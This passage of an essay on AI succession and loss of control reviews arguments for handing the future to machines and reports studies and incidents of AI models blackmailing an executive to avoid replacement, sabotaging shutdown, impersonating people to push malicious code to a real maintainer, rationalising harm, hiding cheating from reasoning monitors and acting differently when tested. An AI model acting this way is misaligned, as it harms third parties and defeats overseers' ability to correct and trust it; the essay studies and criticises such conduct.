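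Land's audience has grown all the same. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that the investor Marc Andreessen counts Land among the "patron saints" of his techno-optimism. But Andreessen wrote in his 2023 manifesto that the techno-capital machine "works for us". *The no-human future* (2026) argues that technologists like Andreessen have taken over the word "accelerationism" and left out Land's central idea, that the machine doesn't work for us.

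*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a party in San Francisco where young employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, questioned Land around a fire pit. The musician Grimes asked him whether people could direct AI towards human ends or it would eat the universe. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

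### Sutton and the worthy successor

Richard Sutton has much better scientific credentials than Land and is more optimistic about the same prospect. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI systems or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. His premises were that humanity has no single authority and no agreement on how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

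The argument so far is only a forecast, and Sutton said that it includes bad outcomes as well as good ones. He gave Patel a separate reason for optimism. In the history of the universe, he said, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. People and animals reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, but designers will understand what they make and so can improve it. He said we can choose to see these beings as our offspring and be proud of them, or see them as strangers and be horrified. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and urged people to embrace it with courage and pride.

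Sutton's view that this is progress is his own value judgement, not a fact about the universe. Today's trained AI systems also don't fit his description of minds that their designers understand. We can choose to call a machine our child, but that doesn't determine whether it has feelings or whether it will leave us enough to eat.

Patel accepted all four steps but objected to welcoming the outcome. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis because they were family. He added that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. Patel wanted people to give AI honesty and integrity, much as parents do with children whose careers they don't try to plan. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but agreed that any change should be voluntary "rather than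 imposed on people". This fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable succession would also happen to people who refuse it.

Sutton also thinks people have duties to the machines. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might be better regarded as citizens than as tools. This argument depends on the machines having moral worth, and it fails if they have no experiences or interests of their own. If so, his forecast would be no weaker, but there would be less reason to be proud of what he predicts.

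Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about building a "worthy successor", an AI so wise and capable that people would prefer it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes one of these meetings, held at the New York Academy of Sciences, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool and help people flourish. Faggella told him he was "in probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

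Of these positions, Faggella's is the most open to refutation, which is a strength. It does not support handing the future to a machine that feels nothing or whose only goal is to make paperclips. But someone has to decide whether a machine is worthy, and there is no accepted test for whether a machine feels anything. A mistake would be impossible to correct once the machine was in charge.

### The claims of people now alive

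Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, attacked the appeal to inevitability long before Sutton made it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of inevitability a "powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because anyone who believes it can stop feeling responsible for what they do. He also insisted that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. His point holds even if the forecast is right, just as murder is wrong even though everyone eventually dies.

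Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, denied that the forecast had to come true. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) recalls how a conversation with Kurzweil and a book by Moravec alarmed him. Moravec had compared people to the South American marsupials that died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Joy doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would remain themselves, and thought the resulting robots "would in no sense be our children". He also quoted the engineer Eric Drexler on tiny self-copying machines that could destroy all life on Earth. Drexler wrote that such machines might be superior in an evolutionary sense without being valuable, which is a good answer to anyone who treats survival as proof of merit.

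Joy proposed "relinquishment", an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by an international convention in 1972. The example shows that governments can sometimes turn down a powerful technology, but also that this is hard to enforce, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Joy admitted that robotics would be even harder to police, since companies want it for ordinary commercial reasons.

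When Bill Joy took his worries about people merging with robots to Danny Hillis, who had built some of the fastest computers of the 1980s, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and we would get used to them. Hillis had also said he would gladly accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. That is a reasonable choice for him to make for himself, but it doesn't commit anyone else. Nor does getting used to the changes make them good for us, since people can get used to things that harm them.

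Moravec answered the charge that he was imposing this future on everyone by saying that the market would offer it. People could choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot. Later they could buy one that learns, then one that seems conscious, and finally one that lovingly explains why they shouldn't do what they want. He was probably right that the robots would sell. But a person who buys a robot to clean the kitchen hasn't agreed to the replacement of humanity, and people who don't buy one will live with the consequences too. If the robots persuaded people to accept replacement afterwards, as Land expects AI to persuade Grimes, that wouldn't count as consent either.

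Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's Singularity, has given Moravec's picture a better defence. He argues that human values have changed enormously over history and would keep changing even if all our descendants were biological. Our great-great-grandchildren may well hold views that would appal us. We don't think this gives us a veto over their lives, so it is unclear why we should have one over descendants made of silicon.

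Hanson is right that the living don't own the future, but they still have a claim not to be killed or starved, whatever their successors' merits. A couple may not kill their neighbours to make room for a larger and happier family. Someone who judges outcomes purely by adding up welfare might reply that enough happy machines would outweigh any number of human deaths, but they would still need to be confident that the machines are happy.

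In a 2023 book on human extinction, the philosopher Émile Torres separated the question of how bad it would be for people to go extinct, with whatever suffering and early death that involved, from the question of whether a world without people would be worse than one with them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, considers a machine whose values don't match ours. If such a machine killed everyone, the harm of going extinct would be enough to condemn it, whatever the answer to the second question. If instead people lived full lives, freely chose to have fewer children and left the world to machines over several centuries, no one would have died early, and the argument would depend on whether the machines' lives were worth having.

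Moravec, Sutton and Faggella have a much stronger argument in that second case. A machine could be indifferent to people and still have a rich life of its own, so its indifference doesn't prove it would be a worthless heir. But a gradual handover requires heirs that are willing to wait, and concern for human welfare would give an indifferent machine no reason to do so.

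## Loss of control: definitions, tests and policy

A gradual handover to machines would be voluntary only if people could refuse it or stop it halfway. Much current research on AI risk is about whether they will keep that ability. Researchers still worry, as Vinge and Bostrom did, about machines that pursue something other than what people want, but few now start from a superintelligence or a goal like making paperclips. They study systems that companies already sell, and since the summer of 2026 they have had records of such systems attacking strangers on the real internet.

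### What counts as loss of control

The nearest thing to an agreed definition comes from the International AI Safety Report (2026), the work of more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which at least one AI system operates outside anyone's control, and people could regain control only at great cost or not at all. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary that such scenarios are still hypothetical. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* lists some of the abilities a system would need to escape control, including evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans.

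*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition. It is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up and Bengio co-chairs. The panel defines loss of control as any situation in which people can't reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Control doesn't have to be hard to regain, so a loss lasting one afternoon could count.

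The panel was assessing an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, though it came close to meeting the panel's while it lasted. Bengio said researchers had long warned about the combination of a misaligned goal (one that people did not intend), the ability to act on it, and surroundings that don't prevent it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks they had been given, so the misaligned goal was apparently just to succeed at a test by any available means.

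Neither definition includes what a system feels about people. The computer in *Colossus*, which rules people for their supposed good, would count as a loss of control, but a machine wholly indifferent to human welfare would not if it stopped whenever someone told it to. Researchers can therefore measure control without determining what a machine cares about, but good results on control are not evidence that the machine cares about people.

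The first edition of the Safety Report, published in January 2025, also distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems evade or resist the people trying to control them. In passive loss, people hand decisions to AI systems and stop supervising them, because the decisions are too fast or too complicated to follow, or have been good enough for so long that nobody checks. Fiction about indifferent superintelligence usually depicts active loss, while the comfortable retirement that Moravec described for humanity is closer to passive loss.

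### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave the fullest account of passive loss in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think another reason is that none of these institutions has been able to work without people. Employers need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so one that ruined everyone who held it would not have spread far.

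AI could remove each of these needs. A company with AI workers has less reason to pay people, and a government that lives on taxes from automated companies has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, many of which neglect their citizens. Strikes and soldiers' refusals to fire on crowds would lose their force. AI systems would also produce much of the culture and increasingly consume it, so ideas could spread without benefiting people.

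People who lose influence over the economy, politics or culture normally use one of the other two to recover it. Workers with little bargaining power, for example, can vote for a minimum wage. But wealthy automated companies could buy political influence, and AI-written media could persuade voters that the minimum wage was a bad idea. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in all three areas would reinforce one another until people had no practical way to reverse them. This could happen without any machine seeking power or any sudden jump in AI ability.

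This explains why Moravec's plan looked fragile. He relied on voters to tax the robot companies, but voters have the most influence when the government needs them for more than their votes.

Making every AI system do what its user wants does not solve the problem of people losing influence because users each do what suits them. A loyal assistant could warn a factory owner that replacing the staff will, along with a million similar decisions, leave people without influence. The owner might agree and still replace them, because a rival will replace theirs.

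A better objection is that societies already look after people they don't need. Pensioners produce little and rarely fight in wars, yet many democracies treat them generously. But pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas the machines in an automated economy would have no such expectation. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case about incentives, but they have much less evidence about how fast the process would run or whether laws made beforehand could restrain it.

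No test of a single model could detect this process, because every system involved might be doing exactly what its owner asked. Recent experiments concern active loss of control.

### The tests of 2025

The tests that first made newspaper headlines are no longer current. In June 2025 Anthropic researchers gave 16 models control of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models mathematics problems and warned them that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it.

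Such results were hard to interpret. A model that blackmailed an executive might have understood that he would suffer and given this no weight, as an indifferent machine would. It might also have misunderstood its situation, or recognised the secret affair and looming dismissal as the start of a thriller and continued the story.

Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the scenario was real, against 6.5 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. This is some evidence against the idea that the model blackmails people only because it believes they are fictional. Confusion about which instruction took priority explains the shutdown results better. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated Palisade's experiment with an instruction that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage disappeared.

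Anthropic (2026) ran a new round of simulations this summer with 14 models from six developers. Its researchers also pointed to a real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting software package, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### The July incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new models can hack. Some challenges require a model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute made the conditions for these tests deliberately permissive, allowing access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

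The institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then inferred that the target network probably fetched software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a project there that was unrelated to the test and maintained by a real person. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the code and, posing as a human, wrote to the maintainer. When an outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, the model used another invented identity to vouch for it. The maintainer refused the change,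 but Mythos 5 kept pressing for approval until it reached its text limit and the run ended. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The people who set the test are partly to blame, because their instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route and made it very difficult or impossible to succeed by permitted means. But a model that can't finish a task within the rules should report that. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions.

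Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the examiners had invented them. When the incident became public, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute did not yet know when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the model was simply mistaken about its surroundings, the incident would be an alarming security failure but would reveal little about what the model cares about.

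### Replays with the facts corrected

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on the institute's behalf. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

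Starting from each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns in some runs, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed. While the model worked on the task, another program simulated responses from the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

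With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with all 16 in place it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) Twenty-five runs are too few to rule out that it would occasionally stop. A model with a one in ten chance of stopping in each run would still attack in all 25 about 7 per cent of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). But a model that was merely mistaken about the maintainer ought to have stopped in most of the runs.

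The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, but the other 22 are more informative. They show that an order to stop nearly always worked, even though facts about a real person's safety never had. One would expect this of a system that gives a lot of weight to its instructions and very little, at that moment, to the person who could be harmed.

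Mythos 5's written reasoning complicates this, because it often argued badly that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether he was real, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as evidence that he wasn't, though many human programmers use such files. In 12 per cent, it found the year, 2026, suspicious. In 17 per cent, it reasoned that no proper exercise would have it attack a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument across the models they tested, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was not real. Less capable Claude models made such arguments less often, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

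The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive is to finish the task. Training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them continue with it. The researchers admit their evidence is indirect, because they have no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

If they are right, the usual choice between calling an AI indifferent and calling it confused is too simple. Mythos 5 was wrong about the maintainer, but its error seems to have depended on its goal. A wholly indifferent machine would not need such excuses, because it could recognize that the man was real and proceed anyway. The excuses suggest that training had given Mythos 5 some objection to harming people, and that it got around the objection instead of acting on it, as people also do, which leaves their victims no better off.

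Role-play is a weaker explanation. A model that thinks it is in a hacking game has some reason to treat every character as part of the game, and Mythos 5 had been told, truthfully, that it was in a security exercise. But in many runs it carried on even after its own summary identified the maintainer as outside the exercise. In the runs where models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so they often didn't consider whether the target was real or fictional, at least in that form.

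The most important finding for the older debate is the gap between what the models said and what they did. Mythos 5 understood that the attack would harm someone and said so when asked, but it attacked him anyway when it returned to its work. This matters because sceptics have often answered the paperclip story by pointing out that language models understand human values perfectly well. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently continued an attack that they said would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap remained in just three models, all from Anthropic.

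### Early doubts and late ones

Anthropic replayed the same run by a different method and got a seemingly contradictory result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started early in the run, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic's researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

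The two studies are more consistent than they first appear. AISI started its replays when the malicious code was ready to send, by which point, on Anthropic's figures, little except an order would stop the model. Anthropic's researchers suggest that "momentum" builds up. The studies also made different edits. AISI put facts into a summary and left the model to draw the moral conclusion, whereas Anthropic wrote that conclusion into the model's own train of thought. A language model tends to continue as it has begun, so some of the fall to 13 per cent may reflect consistency with the edited text rather than concern for anyone.

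Even so, the early replays are evidence against complete indifference. A thought about harm apparently made a large difference in Mythos 5 if it came soon enough, and it would have made none in a machine that gave human welfare no weight. But the model seldom produced the thought unaided.

Confusion is a more plausible explanation for four other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after testers had wrongly told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Such conduct is therefore very rare, although in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity and little reason to attack anyone.

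### Newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped short in the other runs.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
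| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

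GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. It mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, and a more capable model with the same attitude would expect to fail less often. This may explain why the rate rose from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. Astra's result is hard to interpret, though, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

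For Anthropic's models the rate fell instead, from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors. In the company's own replays, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks better training may be part of the reason. AISI is less sure, because the newer models also much more often raise the possibility that their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test might behave differently in real use, or in a test it doesn't recognise.

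*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects figures from a more direct measurement. Anthropic's researchers looked inside their models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice. They found such signs in 32 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for the latest model, Mythos 5.2. The post criticises the company for not publishing how the models' behaviour changes as a result. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would survive outside a test.

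The newer models also seem better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one. Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 challenges, but it was among the models that frequently carried on when the researchers placed them in the middle of the July attack. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports similar results from a separate Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the rate is still too high for the model to be trusted.

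### Steady goals or scattered mistakes

The indifferent superintelligence of the essays pursues one thing relentlessly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether the failures of real models look like that. They gave models the same task many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 every time has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that alternates between 6 and 14 has the same average squared error, all of it variance. The first model behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong target, while the second behaves as though it could not aim. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

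Researchers found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but generally not on the hardest. The researchers concluded that the failures of very capable AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the persistent pursuit of a wrong goal. An accident can still kill many people, but an AI system whose mistakes are inconsistent is unlikely to carry out a long plan against human resistance.

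Mythos 5's conduct looks consistent rather than random. With all the clarifications in place, it attacked 25 times out of 25, and its bad arguments all favoured the same conclusion. Its actions contradicted its words, but they did so quite reliably. However, it was pursuing the goal its testers had set, and it had no further goal when the run ended. Anthropic took a similar view of misconduct by an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the company was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to solve users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its conduct without the company knowing.

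These tests therefore support a narrower version of the older picture, in which indifference depends on the task and the systems have no lasting project of their own. Bostrom's argument about means requires only a capable planner with a goal, whoever supplied it. If a company gave a much more capable system with the same habits a task lasting years, that system would be closer to the machine in the essays.

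All this evidence depends on models writing down their reasoning more or less honestly, and training could change that. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever a second model, reading its written reasoning, caught it planning to cheat. The model largely stopped stating such plans openly, but it kept cheating and hid its intention. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

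The model need not have wanted to deceive anyone to produce that result, because training rewarded a record that looked clean. The effect on a supervisor is the same as if it had, and motivated reasoning can produce that effect without any such penalty in training. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning had justified its conduct as acceptable.

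UK AISI tested whether models undermine safety research and found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem. The institute warned that it could not rule out that models behaved well because they had detected the test.

### Whether competition rules out restraint

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition between companies and between countries would defeat any attempt to hold back. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI companies were still saying much the same, admitting the risks and describing themselves as locked in a race.

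Two months later one of them, Anthropic, put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

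Taken literally, Vinge's claim is false, because Anthropic, a leading company, held back even though strong competitors were close behind and no law required it to. But Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the other companies have not stopped.

Six weeks is also a short time. If Anthropic can make up most of it through the research it is still doing, the company did not give up much, and its decision is weak evidence that it would accept a pause that did it serious harm. Withholding new models from customers is probably the greater sacrifice, because the company loses revenue for as long as it withholds them.

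Competition makes restraint difficult even for companies that would prefer it. Suppose that two companies would both rather go slowly together than race, but each most fears going slowly alone. Each will then race unless it can be confident that the other will go slowly too. Appeals to conscience do little to change that, but a joint commitment that outsiders can check might.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a step in that direction. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

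Auditors could give rivals a reason to trust one another if the standards are strict and the auditors have enough access. These steps help prepare for an agreement to go slowly, but they don't commit anyone to doing so, so they don't yet test Vinge's claim.

Outside scrutiny can also shrink after an accident. AISI has sensibly committed to running such hacking tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and, as eWeek reported, kept its latest model out of the institute's pre-release testing. A company has good reasons to be careful about who runs its most dangerous model and how. But if it regularly restricts outside testing, the public will have to rely on the company's own account of how that model behaves.

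The harder part of Vinge's argument concerns countries. American opponents of regulation often say that slowing down in the United States would give China the lead. This assumes that the Chinese government doesn't see the danger or doesn't mind it. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

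An essay is not binding, and it might serve mainly to win sympathy abroad. A government can publish warnings while its companies build as fast as they can, as the American example shows. Even so, Vinge's race depends on at least one government being unwilling to stop even if the other credibly offered to, and neither has yet made such an offer.

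## What the stories can show, and what AI systems learn from them

Until recently nobody had records of AI systems attacking strangers, and most people's idea of a dangerous machine came from novels and films. Novelists and filmmakers aim to entertain, and they are no better able than anyone else to imagine a superhuman mind. Language models also learn from stories, so fiction might affect how real machines behave even if it has no predictive value.

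### Writing about minds nobody can imagine

The SF Encyclopedia lists several ways for a novelist to keep a superhuman mind mostly out of sight. One is to tell the story through people the change has left behind. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), where intelligence suddenly rises all over the world, these are people with intellectual disabilities. In *Blood Music*, they are people immune to the transformation. Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) links a chimpanzee to a computer, and a human reader can still follow the chimpanzee's new intelligence.

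Other authors put the Singularity in the past, as Stross does in *Singularity Sky*, or stop before it happens. David Marusek's *Counting Heads* (2005) shows people under the strain of its approach. An author can also set the book long afterwards and choose a central character who is unusual in that world but familiar to readers, as Masaki Yamada does in *Ada* (1994) with a far-future version of Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician.

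These methods influence how the stories end. A novel told from outside nearly always leaves some people alive, because a witness has to live long enough to say what happened. *Marooned in Realtime* has its time travellers, and *Golem XIV* has a scientist to write the afterword. The writers needed survivors whether or not they thought survival likely, so these endings are a poor guide to whether anyone would survive.

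Malice also makes for better plots than indifference. A machine that hates people will threaten them and explain itself, which gives the hero an opponent to outwit. An indifferent machine has no reason to talk to anyone, and if it is competent, the struggle may be over before people know it has begun. In 2002 Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct and nobody takes its place. He thought this might be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". A gradual loss of political influence would be just as hard to film. The many hateful machines in fiction therefore show what audiences enjoy, and the scarcity of indifferent ones isn't evidence that they are unlikely in reality.

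### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that more than half the time he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that these people don't believe the films but treat them as historical cases. They ask whether a very clever AI "didn't" lead to nuclear war, as if this had already happened.

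Someone once argued that Vinge expected little from brain-computer links. Their evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if they were real.

One of Yudkowsky's objections is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can give three outcomes 45, 30 and 20 per cent and leave the rest open, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details, each of which makes the whole less probable. Another is that a story skips most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. One bit of evidence halves their number. Yudkowsky called the plot of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition", meaning one of 2^100 possible futures, or about 10^30. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would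 narrow these down to four, and two more would identify one. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is acting as if they already had the first 98 bits. The number is only illustrative, but the objection applies to any detailed scenario, including a serious one about paperclips.

Stories are more useful for finding possibilities than for judging them. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, quotes the scholar Isabella Hermann, who describes science fiction as using an invented but scientifically explainable novelty to ask "what if" questions. One coherent story can refute a claim that something is inconceivable. Golem loses interest, which is a third possibility for readers who assume that a thinking machine must either obey people or rebel against them. But a novelist can hide an inconsistency that an essayist would have to resolve, as Lem did when he gave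 curiosity to a mind that supposedly wants nothing.

Yudkowsky's history supports this use of fiction. He was plotting a story when he gave up his belief in ethical superintelligence. The story led him to an idea that he could then examine without it, and he never used the plot as evidence.

### The religious comparison

Critics have mocked the Singularity as a religious idea since at least the 1990s. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the world's final troubles.

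David Brin, another novelist, put the comparison in historical context in his contribution to the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. He wrote that people had always hoped to reach a higher state, usually through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. In the previous century many had looked to knowledge and skill instead, which Brin called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasm of the 1950s and the space colonies of the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society.

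Brin then said he thought a Singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He explained that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that people would have to become much wiser or perish. This reasoning comes close to the habit he had just described, since the awfulness of one future is not evidence that a better one will happen.

In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in detail that Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat a pattern from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers in those apocalypses feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect to live in a perfect one, with new and better bodies. In the technological version, people escape their biological bodies by becoming software.

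That pattern closely fits Moravec's hopes for copied minds and the young Yudkowsky's faith in Powers who would discover the meaning of life, but it fits the indifferent superintelligence badly. An apocalypse ends in judgement of how people have behaved, whereas an indifferent machine would judge no one and would treat believers no better than sceptics.

Even where the resemblance is close, it doesn't make a belief false. Prophets described fire from the sky long before anyone built nuclear weapons, and the weapons still work. What the resemblance does affect is the value of other people's conviction. Suppose that the idea of a Singularity is so attractive that it would win many followers in 90 per cent of worlds where one is coming and in 80 per cent of worlds where none is. Someone who starts at even odds and learns only that it has many followers should then move to

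0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

The followers' enthusiasm is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make their arguments any better or worse, and critics still have to answer them.

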